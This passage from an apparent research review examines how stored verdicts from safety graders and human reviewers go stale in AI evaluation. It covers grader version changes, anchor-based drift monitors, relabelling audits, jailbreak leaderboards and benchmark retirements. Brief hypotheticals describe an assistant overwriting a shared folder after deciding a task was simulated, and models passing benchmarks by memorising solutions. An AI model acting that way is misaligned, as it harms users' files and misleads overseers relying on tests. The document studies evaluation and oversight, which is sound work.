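They chose these thresholds after seeing most of their data, then tried them on two new pairs of graders. GPT-5.5 graded the 48 test proposals 0.45 standard deviations more strictly than GPT-5.4, and 12.5% of them crossed the pass mark, so the recommendation was to calibrate. Of 220 other proposals, 33% crossed the pass mark without calibration and 19% with it. DeepSeek's larger model was more lenient than its smaller one, and the recommendation was again to calibrate.

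The OpenAI trial appears to have skipped the second question. On the 48 proposals, the rankings by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 agreed with a tau of 0.85, while repeated runs of each version had taus of 0.89 and 0.92. By the published rule, the team should have rescored everything. The 19% of proposals that still changed sides of the pass mark after calibration also support rescoring, although some of those changes are noise. If a safety team used a pass mark like this to decide which responses people read, changing the grader would have changed about a third of its decisions on identical material, and almost a fifth of all its decisions would still have been different after calibration.

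### The same robot runs in opposite orders

Graders that use ordinary code instead of a language model can also cause these problems. Jiang (2026), in *Rewarding Success as Risk*, audited VLA-Arena, a public leaderboard for models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Its grader is code that adds penalty points when, for example, the robot's gripper touches an obstacle or an object falls over. A lower total is supposed to mean a safer robot.

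The project rewrote this code in July 2026. Jiang recorded 500 runs of the model π0 and 600 of the model SmolVLA on five tasks, then scored the same recordings with both the old and new code.

| | π0 | SmolVLA | Apparently safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 89% | 36% | |
| Average penalty, old grader | 6.4 | 3.9 | SmolVLA |
| Average penalty, new grader | 1.1 | 15.3 | π0 |

The old grader checked whether an object had fallen by comparing its position with one saved at the start. But the test then moved the objects to a fixed starting arrangement without updating the saved positions, so a teapot that now faced another way could count as fallen. Jiang confirmed this by keeping the robot still. The old grader marked the teapots as fallen in 87% of the checks. In another group of tasks, it marked every stationary obstacle as fallen because the saved positions were about 7 cm too high.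 The new grader reported no falls in the 5,720 checks.

The old grader also added the penalty for falls only when the robot completed its task. π0 completed far more tasks, so it collected far more false penalties. Without the penalties for falls, the difference between the two models almost disappeared.

The new ranking isn't necessarily right either. The new grader penalises failed runs more heavily, partly because it counts contact with obstacles at every step, and SmolVLA failed more often. Jiang does not treat either order as a valid safety ranking. The reversal also comes from only five tasks, although it appeared again with fresh recordings. The audit shows that changing the grader can reverse a safety comparison even when the robots' movements stay the same.

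If people had been reviewing these flags, they would have seen in the recordings that the teapot was upright and correctly stored "false alarm". The new grader reports a fall only if an object tilts by more than 30 degrees, so reusing that verdict would now dismiss teapots that had really tipped over. In the release notes, the project labelled the revision a bug fix and a "non-breaking change", which a team could easily take to mean that its old verdicts were still good.

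Scores from the old and new graders can also end up side by side. Jiang found that 26 of the 30 leaderboard entries had scores consistent with the old grader, and the downloadable package still contained the faulty check. Jiang recommends publishing the exact grader version with every result, saving detailed records of each run so that others can rescore it later, and testing every grader revision on a robot that does nothing. Safety teams could similarly give each new grader a few plain refusals and harmless replies, since any flag on those would be a mistake.

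### An old grader and an unfamiliar model

A team that keeps its old grader avoids these changes, but the next model may write responses unlike any the grader was checked on. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) point out in *PromptOps* that even an unchanged grader can lose agreement with people, because the cases it grades have changed.

The accuracy of safety graders varies with the model that wrote the response. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses from four open models attacked with harmful requests. It then compared four widely used safety graders with those labels on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would be right half the time. When the harmful requests were sent undisguised, one grader correctly judged 45% of the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from Gemma 3 27B. Accuracy also varied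 with the type of attack and the subject of the request.

These figures understate how accurate the graders would be in everyday use. To save labour, people labelled only responses that another grader had already flagged as harmful. That left out plain refusals, which are easy to classify, and kept harmless responses that the other grader had wrongly flagged. The graders and models are also old, and a current grader might do much better. The more useful finding for a team with stored verdicts is that the same grader's accuracy differed by 13 percentage points between two models.

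The selection does make the data resemble triage, where people also read only what a program has flagged. Of the 6,642 flagged responses, people judged 1,437 (22%) harmful and the other 5,205 harmless. Treating this whole type of flag as a false alarm would be risky even for the models in the study, since more than one flag in five was right. The share could also be quite different for the next model.

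Adding more graders did not reliably help. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that, on some kinds of request, the graders agreed almost unanimously on answers that people considered wrong. Agreement among automated graders is therefore a poor reason to skip a human check of a new model's responses.

Writing style is one likely cause of grader error. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) had eleven older models grade pairs of responses that were identical except that one began with an apology. The correct answer was that both were equally safe, but most of the graders preferred the apologetic version, and GPT-4 Turbo did so almost every time. The effect was smaller when the two responses came from different models, with an added apology raising a model's share of wins by up to 15 percentage points. If version 2 of a model is trained to apologise less, a grader with this bias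 might flag it more often than version 1 for the same content. The grader might also miss a harmful answer from a version that apologises first.

Kleinkop and colleagues suggest rewriting the grader's instructions as new human feedback comes in. In tests on customer-service conversations, this restored some of the agreement lost after they deliberately changed the mix of cases. But they warn that a revision can make the grader fail on cases it used to handle well. Each rewrite also changes the grader, so a team that follows this advice has to check its stored verdicts after every rewrite.

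### When freezing is right

A team can keep reusing a human verdict on a saved response, at least until the standard for judging it changes. An anchor set is a collection of these responses and their verdicts. The team uses it to test the grader by having it score the same responses again at regular intervals. A new release of the model under test cannot affect the results, because the anchor set contains none of its responses. If the scores change by more than the usual noise, the grader must have changed, through a new version, prompt or settings.

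When a team replaces its grader on a known date, it can score the anchors with both versions. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. The smallest change, 19 points out of 1,000, required about 100 essays. Tracking the correlation between the grader's marks and human marks is a common alternative, but it does not show when a grader becomes stricter with everyone. The twelve graders all had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human marks, yet the harshest grader's marks were on average 219 points lower than the most generous grader's.

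Anchors should include examples of each kind of response that the grader has to tell apart. Zhang and Yang found that about 24 anchors were enough for a working grader, provided they deliberately included both sound and flawed proposals. When they chose only eight at random, 62% of the samples lacked one of the two kinds, so they could not be used to test whether the grader told them apart.

### Telling a grader change from a model change

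A provider may also change a grader without telling anyone. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) presents a monitor for companies that continuously score their product's responses. A cheap grader scores every response, and a more expensive one scores a sample. If the scores fall, the product may have become worse or the expensive grader may have become stricter, and the company cannot tell which from the scores alone.

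Li's solution is to mix anchors into the stream. In the main configuration there are 200 of them, all with human ratings. After every five ordinary responses, the program picks one anchor at random and the expensive grader scores it again. With the grader's score *y* and the human rating *h* both on a scale from 0 to 1, the program calculates

gap = (*y* − *h* + 1) ÷ 2

A gap of 0.5 means the grader and the human agree, and a lower gap means the grader is harsher. Before monitoring begins, Li averages the gap over all the anchors to get a baseline, *q*. Because the monitor checks only for departures from this baseline, the grader doesn't have to agree with people perfectly, and a few mistakes in the human ratings do little harm.

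The program accumulates evidence as if it were placing bets. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets before each check that the gap will be below the baseline. The check then multiplies the money by

1 + *λ* × (*q* − gap)

where *λ* is the size of the bet, which the program sets using earlier checks only. If the grader hasn't changed, the gap equals *q* on average, and the money neither grows nor shrinks on average. If the grader has become harsher, the bets tend to win and the money multiplies. A second series of bets covers the possibility that the grader has become more lenient.

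Suppose the baseline is 0.50 and an update lowers every score by 0.10, which lowers the gap to 0.45. With *λ* set to 1, each check multiplies the money by 1.05, and the total passes 100 after 95 checks. At one check per five ordinary responses, that takes 475 responses. Real scores vary, so the money would sometimes fall, and the program adjusts the bets as results come in.

The alarm threshold comes from Ville's inequality, which implies that someone who starts with one unit and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100 units. Li's main dataset rates each response on five qualities, such as correctness and coherence, and each quality needs two series of bets, one in each direction. With ten series and a threshold of 100, the chance that an unchanged grader ever sets off the alarm is at most 10%. This limit holds however long the monitor runs and however often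 someone checks it.

A separate set of bets watches for a fall in the product's scores. A stricter grader can set off this product alarm as well, sometimes before the anchor alarm. The monitor therefore waits for a certain number of further responses, called the guard window, before it blames the product. It can reach three conclusions, which Li calls verdicts, although no human reviewer is involved:

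- Nothing has changed, if neither alarm goes off.
- The grader has changed, if the anchor alarm goes off on its own, before the product alarm or within the guard window after it.
- The product has changed, if the product alarm goes off and the guard window passes without an anchor alarm.

In one simulated run, the grader became stricter after response 300. The anchor alarm went off at response 735 and the product alarm at 1,098, so the monitor correctly reported a grader change. A team with only the product alarm would have looked for a fault in a product that had not changed.

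### How well the monitor worked

Li first replaced the expensive grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient. The monitor detected the change in all 60 runs, typically after about 500 responses. A stricter count in the same paper gives 97%, probably because two of the alarms went off before the change. All 60 runs simulate the same replacement, with the data drawn differently each time, so they do not show that the monitor would catch other updates as reliably. On a second dataset, of text summaries, the monitor caught the same replacement in 50 of 60 runs and reported no change in the other 10.

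This test could not show whether the monitor distinguishes a changed grader from a worse product, because the product alarm responds only to falling scores and a more lenient grader does not lower them. Li therefore also told the original grader to choose the lower mark when in doubt. In half of the 120 runs for each dataset, the product became worse at the same time.

| Guard window | Grader change blamed on the product, main dataset | Same error, summaries |
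|---|---|---|
| 50 responses | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| 150 responses | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| 300 responses | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

With the longest window, the monitor correctly attributed 110 of the 120 runs on the main dataset. It did better on the summaries because the new instructions lowered those scores more, so the anchor alarm went off sooner. When both the grader and the product had changed, "grader changed" counted as the correct answer, so a team that got this result would still have to find out whether the product had become worse.

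The monitor depends on having enough anchors. In another test, Li used 50 anchors, rescored one after every 20 responses, and artificially lowered the grader's scores by a large amount. The product alarm usually went off well before the anchor alarm. With a guard window of 50 responses, the monitor wrongly reported a change in the product in 48 of 60 runs.

Li also tried the usual method, a rolling test that compares recent anchor scores with the baseline each time a new score arrives. When nothing changed, it raised a false alarm in 75% of runs, and in 67% of runs on the summaries. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and a run with up to 240 anchor scores repeats the test many times. The betting method raised a false alarm in 2 of 60 runs on each dataset. It reacted more slowly, but a team that gets false alarms in most runs will soon stop investigating alarms.

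The full system cost about 64% as much as scoring every response with the expensive grader. Most of that went to monitoring the product, and about 20 percentage points went to the anchors. A team that tests models only before a release could more simply rescore all the anchors at the beginning and end of each test. If the scores match, the grader probably did not change in between.

### What anchors miss

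Anchors cannot show that the human standard has changed. Suppose the team bans unprompted accusations, and one anchor is the candy email, labelled "acceptable" under the old rule. A grader that still follows the old rule will match the label, so the monitor raises no alarm even though the grader and the label are now wrong. If the team updates the grader to follow the new rule, its score for the email changes and the monitor may raise an alarm, even though the grader is now right. Li recommends having people relabel the anchors under the current standard and calculating a new baseline.

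The anchors may also differ from the responses the team cares about. In Zhang and Yang's study, the anchors overstated the change in Gemma (0.30 standard deviations, compared with 0.11 on the other proposals) and understated the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 (0.45 compared with 0.73). Both sets came from the same collection of proposals, so the mismatch could be larger between anchors written by last year's model and responses from a new one. If the new model's style misleads the grader, the grader will still score the old anchors as accurately as before, so the anchors won't reveal the problem.

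A change limited to one topic is also easy to miss. Li's monitor combines anchors from all topics, so a grader that became more lenient only about cybersecurity would barely move the average. A safety team could keep separate anchors for each category of harm, but it would need more anchors, and running more tests means either more false alarms or slower detection.

Adding new anchors at every release partly addresses this problem. The old anchors show whether the grader has changed, and the new ones, a human-labelled sample of the new model's responses, show whether the grader can still judge that model. The sample should include responses the grader did not flag, because reviewers who read only flagged responses will never find the failures it missed.

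## What human re-review finds in old labels

Triage verdicts, anchor sets and the answer keys of ordinary tests all depend on people having judged correctly the first time. Researchers can check this by asking people to judge the same material again. Because the material hasn't changed, a different verdict must come from the first reviewer, the second reviewer or the standard they applied, rather than from a change in the model.

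### A blind second reading

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested how well leading models resist jailbreaks aimed at getting help with weapons and cyberattacks. Five red teamers at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, labelled 600 responses to check the study's automated grader. They first practised on ten shared examples and refined their instructions. A response counted as jailbroken only if it gave specific, usable help with the harmful request.

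The grader and the first reviewer disagreed on 84 responses. The reviewer labeled 74 of them as jailbreaks that the grader had not flagged, and dismissed the grader's flag on the other 10. Reviewers then judged all 84 again. They reversed the first reviewer's label on 16 of the 74 and 2 of the 10, or 18 in total (21%).

The second round was blind: reviewers saw the request and the response, but not the first label, the grader's verdict or which of the two had found a jailbreak. Otherwise, they might have deferred to a colleague or been swayed by the grader. After this round, the grader's agreement with people rose from 86% to 89%, and the share of jailbreaks it missed fell from 28.5% to 23.6%. These gains would be hard to trust without blinding, because the project benefited whenever a reversal turned an apparent mistake by the grader into a correct result.

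The blinding could have gone further. Every response in the second round was disputed, so a reviewer who knew the round's purpose could have expected to find mistakes. Including some undisputed responses would have prevented that expectation and shown how often the grader and the first reviewer made the same mistake.

The 21% overstates the general error rate because it excludes the 516 responses that nobody reread in that round. If all of those labels were right, the first reviewers were wrong on 18 of 600, or 3%. In a separate check, a second person had independently labelled a fifth of the sample and agreed with the first label about 90% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.80). If the two people made independent mistakes equally often, about 5% of the labels were wrong.

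However, an error rate of 3% to 5% may be too low for stored "false alarm" verdicts. Every false alarm is a disputed case, so the closest match is the group of 10 dismissed flags, 2 of which turned out to be real jailbreaks. Ten cases are far too few for a reliable estimate (the 95% confidence interval is about 6% to 51%), but they are a reason to trust dismissed flags less than the average label.

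### Audits of safety labels

In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had people relabel 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset for training and testing safety classifiers. The new labels matched the old ones on 72% of the prompts. The researchers had chosen difficult prompts, which a set of classifiers rated as 35% to 65% likely to be harmful, so the mismatch rate across the whole dataset is probably much lower.

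Most of the 357 mismatches between old and new labels could come from prompts that careful people read differently, so it would also be wrong to call all of those old labels errors. Several annotators independently labelled 225 of the prompts, and their kappa was only 0.55. If they called about half the prompts harmful, they disagreed with each other on about 22%, which is only slightly less often than the new labels contradicted the old ones (28%).

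An audit of agent transcripts found far fewer problems with the basic verdict. *ATBench* (2026) is a benchmark of 1,000 synthetic transcripts in which AI agents use tools, some safely and some not. Human reviewers checked the whole set and changed the safe-or-unsafe label on only 5 transcripts (0.5%), but they changed 165 of the finer labels, which record where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm followed. In a separate test, people agreed on how the agent failed only 67.3% of the time. The basic label may be easier to assign here than in real logs, because the transcripts were generated around planned risks. The disagreement over finer labels still matters for teams that record a reason with each verdict, because two reviewers can agree that a response is a failure but disagree about why.

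In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which developers have used to train many models. They reread 4,200 randomly chosen responses that the dataset lists as the harmless choice and found that 43.7% were harmful, 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to perform, and 11.8% were acceptable refusals or explanations.

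The original workers read two responses and picked the more harmful one, so the response in the "harmless" column was only the less harmful of the two. When both were harmful, a harmful response ended up in that column. The 43.7% figure therefore does not mean that the workers got that share of their labels wrong. Later users misread the labels as judgments of whether each response was harmless on its own. A safety team could make the same mistake if a reviewer wrote "acceptable" to mean "no worse than the last version" and a colleague later took it to mean "safe".

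Labels in the 44.5% group are also risky to reuse, because the group includes nonsense, repetitions of the question and replies from models that did not understand the request. These labels are as unreliable for reuse as the verdict on the village-fair ticket program that did not run.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports the same problem with comparative labels in another dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, where GPT-4o-mini judged 82.2% of the preferred responses to be unsafe. On pairs from Anthropic's dataset, GPT-4o-mini judged only 6.6% of the preferred responses unsafe, while human readers called 43.7% harmful. This gap shows how much the result of an audit can depend on who does the judging and what they count as harm. It doesn't measure GPT-4o-mini's errors, because the samples and definitions differ.

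### How saturation magnifies old errors

A few wrong labels have little effect on the test results while a model still fails often. As the model improves, the same labels account for a growing share of its recorded failures.

Suppose a test has 1,000 items and the answer key is wrong on 20 of them. When a model answers one of those 20 correctly, the test records a failure. If the model is truly right 80% of the time, on those items as on the others, the results are:

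- right answers recorded as failures: 20 × 0.80 = 16
- real failures: 1,000 × 0.20 = 200
- share of recorded failures that are false: 16 ÷ (16 + 200) = 7.4%

If a later model is right 99% of the time, the same calculation gives 19.8 false failures and 10 real ones, so 66% of the recorded failures (19.8 ÷ 29.8) are false.

| Model truly right | Real failures | False failures | Share of recorded failures that are false |
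|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 16 | 7% |
| 90% | 100 | 18 | 15% |
| 95% | 50 | 19 | 28% |
| 98% | 20 | 19.6 | 49% |
| 99% | 10 | 19.8 | 66% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 20 | 95% |

The number of false failures hardly changes, while the real ones almost disappear. Once the model's true failure rate drops below the labels' error rate, here 2%, most recorded failures are false. The calculation assumes that a wrong answer never matches a wrong label. On a test with only two possible labels, a wrong answer to a mislabeled item always matches the label. This would hide a few real failures and change the two shares of false failures only to 7.5% and 67%.

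All 20 mistakes have been in the labels since the first day. But a team that rereads its recorded failures after each release would find more and more of them to be false, and might wrongly conclude that its labels were going out of date.

Timm and colleagues report that jailbreaks rarely worked on GPT-5.5. The first reviewers marked only 5 of 100 randomly chosen responses as jailbroken, and a blind second reading reversed all five labels. Jailbreaks worked much more often on Grok 4.3, where the second reading reversed only 3 of 163 such labels. For both models, the reviewers reread only the responses where the grader disagreed with the first label.

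The largest measurement of the effect comes from image recognition. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard test that people have relabelled twice. According to one relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong, but the share rises to 61% among the images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong.

Guo relates the two shares with a short formula:

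share of wrong labels among the failures = *π* × *c* ÷ *f*

Here *π* is the share of wrong labels in the whole test, *c* is the share of wrongly labelled images that every classifier fails, and *f* is the share of all images that every classifier fails. If *π* is 11.1%, *f* is 3.8% and the result is 61%, then *c* is about 21%. The same figures imply that fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled images were failed by every classifier, so a wrongly labelled image was about 12 times as likely to be failed by all of them.

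Building a regression suite from past failures can raise the share of wrong labels, because it also collects mistakes by the people who labelled them. This doesn't always happen. ImageNet-A, a published test of images that an earlier classifier got wrong, had about 10% wrong labels in Guo's audit, no more than ImageNet itself. After the classifier had filtered the images, the test's builders had people pick out clear images of single objects, which may have removed many errors. The test also covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and Guo found that restricting the categories weakens the effect.

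### Tests that developers retired or repaired

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, in February 2026, partly for this reason. In the test, a model has to fix a real problem in open-source software, and hidden tests are then run on its code. Three experts independently screened each problem in 2024, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed fair. That screening is a kind of frozen verdict, because developers kept relying on it for every new model.

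In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-benchVerified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, such as hidden tests that required a function name not given in the task.

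These 138 problems were selected because a model often failed them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole test. About 82 problems were faulty, which is 16% of the 500 even if all the others were sound. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier estimated that roughly 5% to 10% of the problems were invalid, and noted that a looser criterion would give a figure near the bottom of that range. The problems had not changed since 2024, so these verdicts were wrong from the start, unless the later reviewers were stricter. The 2024 reviewers also couldn't see stronger models' failures, which later helped direct attention to the faulty problems.

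OpenAI retired the test both because of faulty problems and because it found that leading models had seen some of the problems or solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. A wrong label that once caused false failures can therefore later result in a pass for a model that has memorised the expected answer.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that advice as well. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter selected 286 of the 731 public tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one. The engineers formed their own opinions before reading the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks (34.1% of the 731) to be broken, compared with 200 in a separate review that relied on AI agents and a researcher's final judgment.

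Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired the test instead. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, they changed 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, a total of 66%. This is nearly twice OpenAI's figure for the same 731 tasks, but it includes 223 tasks where the only specific change was to the files used for grading. Without them, the total is 257, or 35%, which is close to OpenAI's figure, although the two teams may not have objected to the same tasks.

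The team also had a second engineer write code from each revised instruction without having seen the original task or the reference solution. They kept the revision only if the code passed the hidden tests. This is a stronger check than asking whether the new wording looks clear, because an engineer who already knows the answer may not notice what the instruction leaves out.

Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, so it fails only four. If those four tasks still have faults, none of its failures is real. Maintaining a saturated test therefore means checking it again after each repair. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) argues for this continuous maintenance and describes how audited repairs to another coding test became Terminal-Bench 2.1. Users can at least see from a new version number that old and new results may not be comparable.

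### Reviewers who revise their criteria

The second reviewers described so far mostly tried to apply a fixed standard. But people often work out what they want only by reading responses. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. They watched nine software practitioners use a tool for checking a language model's output. The model had to pick out well-known people, places and organisations from tweets, and the participants decided what counted as a good answer.

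Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants at first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. They could therefore reject an answer early on and pass the same answer later.

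One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that did not seem bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. A team that freezes verdicts to keep its trend line comparable makes the same choice on a larger scale, keeping the grades consistent even though some no longer reflect what the reviewer thinks.

The study shows that criteria drift happens, but it doesn't measure how many old grades the participants would have changed. The participants were also inventing their own criteria, in sessions of up to 40 minutes. Trained safety reviewers with a written policy probably drift less, though they may still drift when a new model behaves in a way the policy doesn't cover.

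Later verdicts are not always better. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), subject experts set criteria in advance, then tended to add others about formatting and readability after seeing the models' outputs. The researchers ask whether these additions are real progress or a reaction to the particular outputs. In safety testing, reviewers could get used to a model's faults and relax their criteria a little at each release. If they reread everything each time, they would gradually accept behaviour that the first reviewers were right to reject.

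In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators became more familiar with the criteria over two rounds of rating chatbot answers, but not necessarily more accurate. They sometimes valued length and apparent effort above factual accuracy. A reviewer's second verdict may therefore differ from the first because of experience, habit or the style of the response.

One remedy is to let most of the drift happen before anyone stores a verdict. A participant in Shankar and colleagues' study suggested making everyone look at 20 examples first. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes a scoring tool based on a similar idea, in which users develop criteria from real outputs, then turn them into rules that must account for every case. Reviewers could develop their criteria the same way from a varied set of flagged responses, write down the resulting standard and change it only through a dated revision.

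### When published rules change

A developer can also change the standard openly. OpenAI publishes dated versions of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version on 29 October 2026, replacing earlier rules such as those in the *Model Spec* (2025). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the previous one and identified the changes.

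One new rule directly affects safety tests. A model must treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task shows signs of being a simulation or an evaluation. Suppose version 1 of the office assistant realised that the candy factory was simulated and overwrote a shared folder while writing its summary, and a reviewer recorded "acceptable" because the model had correctly concluded that no real files were at risk. Under the October rule, the same saved response is a failure.

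The earlier rules already required models to control their side effects, so a stricter reviewer might have called this a failure before October. The new rule reverses only verdicts where reviewers excused the behaviour because it happened in a test.

Another change might reverse some verdicts in the opposite direction. Users can now override the general rule about controlling and reporting side effects, which they couldn't do before. If a user had told the assistant not to worry about side effects and it obeyed, an old verdict of "real failure" might now be wrong. The practical difference is uncertain, because Mowshowitz reports Claude Opus's assessment that nothing changed functionally, given what users could already do. He also considers the new Model Spec similar to the old one overall, so most stored verdicts would probably still be correct.

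GuardML's *OpenAI's Under-18 Principles*, a blog post that relies partly on reporting by TechCrunch, describes a section added to the Model Spec for teenage users. Models must now avoid immersive romantic role-play with them. If a reviewer had passed such a role-play under the earlier rules, the verdict would have to change even though the conversation is the same.

Rule changes can also distort comparisons between models. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, reported that successive models had improved on tests of how well they followed the rules. OpenAI attributed most of the improvement to better alignment but acknowledged that policy updates might explain some of it. It also said that it would not announce every future revision. A team that judges responses by the Model Spec therefore needs to check for new versions itself and store the version date with each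 verdict.

### Telling error, disagreement and a changed standard apart

A single re-review of a saved response, even a blind one, isn't enough to determine whether a changed label reflects an original error, a reasonable disagreement, or a changed standard. Some of the 18 labels that changed in the jailbreak study could have been close calls that a third reviewer would have changed back.

To separate the three, several people need to judge the same saved response under both the old and the new rules:

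1. Draw saved responses at random from the whole file, including undisputed ones, and remove the stored verdict, the grader's result and the model version.
2. Randomly assign some reviewers to the old rules and others to the new ones. If the same people used both, what they had learned from the new rules could affect how they applied the old ones.
3. Have at least three reviewers, and preferably five, judge each response independently under each set of rules.
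4. Include some responses with known answers, to find out how often the reviewers themselves make mistakes.

The pattern of answers then points to the cause.

| Finding | Reviewers using the old rules | Reviewers using the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Original error | Agree with each other but not with the stored verdict | Usually give the same answer as the first group |
| Reasonable disagreement | Split | Usually split as well |
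| Changed standard | Agree with the stored verdict | Agree with each other on a different verdict |

The number of reviewers matters because people can agree by chance. If a case is so close that each reviewer is equally likely to decide either way, three reviewers will all contradict the stored verdict one time in eight. With five, this happens only one time in 32.

The responses with known answers can greatly change the result. In part of Guo's audit, one annotator working blind found that 41% of the labels were wrong. Correcting for the errors this annotator had probably missed raised the estimate to 57%. Even large relabelling projects do not settle every case. The two human relabellings of ImageNet agree for only 86% of the images on whether the original label is right.

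Ten readings per response would be too expensive for a large file, so a team would normally apply this design to a random sample. The team could save more money by starting with one blind reading and adding others only where the new reader disagrees with the stored verdict. This misses some errors, because the first new reader will sometimes repeat the original mistake.

Contested cases need their own label. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of tests in which models apply written policies, notes that a corrected version of the expert exam HLE separates its questions into verified, revised and uncertain. A safety team could do the same with its triage verdicts and keep the uncertain ones out of the file it reuses automatically. If competent reviewers disagree about a response that one of them has already judged, the team has little reason to apply that verdict to a response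 none of them has read.

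## Reusing verdicts in working evaluation pipelines

A team that keeps uncertain verdicts out of its file still has to decide how long to reuse the others. Engineers already reuse automatic test results, approvals of an AI agent's work and dismissals of code warnings, and researchers have measured some of the errors this causes.

### Reused test results at Meta

*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studies an agent at Meta that answers questions about data and has tens of thousands of monthly users. The agent's main test has 519 questions and takes about three hours to run. It measures capability, and an automated grader marks each answer as a pass or a fail, with no human triage. The researchers collected 574 runs over 52 days, then replayed the later 287 to see what score the team would have reported if it had run only some of the questions and filled in the rest from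 earlier results.

The rule for reusing a result depends on how consistent the question has been. Let *h* be the share of runs in the past seven days in which the agent passed the question. The team reuses the result if

min(*h*, 1 − *h*) ≤ threshold

and the question has at least five recent results. It fills in whichever outcome was more common. With a threshold of 0.10, a question that the agent passed in 19 of 20 runs counts as a pass without being run again. If the agent passed it in only 16 of 20 runs, the less common outcome has a share of 0.20, so the team runs the question. The program rebuilds the list of reusable results every day.

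| Threshold | Questions run | Average score error with reuse | Error of a random sample of similar size | Reused results that were wrong, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 20.3% | 7.36 points | 2.94 points | 9% |
| 0.10 | 50.7% | 3.22 points | 1.46 points | 7% |
| 0.03 | 69.1% | 1.54 points | 0.93 points | 5% |
| 0.00 | 81.6% | 0.81 points | 0.69 points | 4% |

The random samples were slightly smaller than the sets of questions run under the reuse rule, but they gave more accurate scores at every level. A team that only wants the overall score would therefore do better to run a random two-thirds of the questions and ignore the old results.

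The last column is calculated from the published figures. All of the error comes from the reused results, because the other questions have their real outcomes. At a threshold of 0.00, the team reused about 95 results, and the average error of 0.81 points equals 4.2 questions. Wrong passes and wrong fails partly cancel in the score, so at least 4.2 of the 95 were wrong on average. The figure is approximate because some runs lacked results for up to a fifth of the questions.

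That minimum of 4% is surprisingly high, since these questions had given the same result in every recorded run of the past week. She and Lin describe the agent as fairly mature, with limited change from day to day. Some of the errors could come from rare failures or from a few runs in which a trial change broke the agent. But regression tests are supposed to catch such changes, and reusing a pass would hide them.

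### Why rankings survived better than scores

Reuse ranked runs much more accurately than it estimated their scores. With about 20% of the questions run, its score error was two and a half times that of a random sample, but its rank correlation with the full results was nearly the same (0.904 against 0.911 for the random sample, where 1 means the same order). With just over two-thirds run, its rank correlation was higher than that of random sampling (0.992 against 0.983), even though its score error was larger.

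She and Lin do not explain this difference, but their rule suggests two causes. One is rounding. Suppose the agent passes each of 100 questions in 80% of runs and each of another 50 in 20% of runs. On average it passes 90 questions, but the rule counts 100 passes and 50 fails. This overstates every run's score by about ten questions without changing the order of the runs. The other is that the rule runs the questions with mixed results, which are the ones most likely to separate a good run from a bad one.

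A correct ranking can help a developer choose between two candidate versions. It is much less useful for finding hidden safety failures, because a reused "safe" verdict can be wrong for both versions without changing their order. She and Lin acknowledge that they did not measure how many regressions each method would miss.

Meta's team did not adopt reuse. It sorted the questions by difficulty, divided them into equal groups and now runs one typical question from each. With 200 questions, this method had an error of 1.40 points, compared with 1.79 for a random sample and 4.62 for reuse. Choosing each question based on the previous answers reduced the error to 1.03 points but was harder to operate. She and Lin recommend recalibrating after any material change to the agent's model, prompts or tools, and running the full test periodically as a check.

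The five-result minimum would be hard to meet with human verdicts. If reviewers judge each probe once per release and releases come every two months, a probe qualifies only eight months after its first review. A team that freezes a verdict after one review is in effect using the strictest threshold without the minimum, and every probe passes because a single verdict always agrees with itself.

### Conditions for reusing a human decision

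Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, deal with human decisions directly. They designed a system for approving actions that are hard to undo, such as merging an AI agent's code into a company's main program. A person's earlier approval can stand in for a new one only if three conditions hold:

- The written policy is the same version as before.
- The context is equivalent. A program reduces each case to a standard form, called a key, and the old and new keys must match exactly.
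- The earlier reviewer's authority is still valid and sufficient for this decision.

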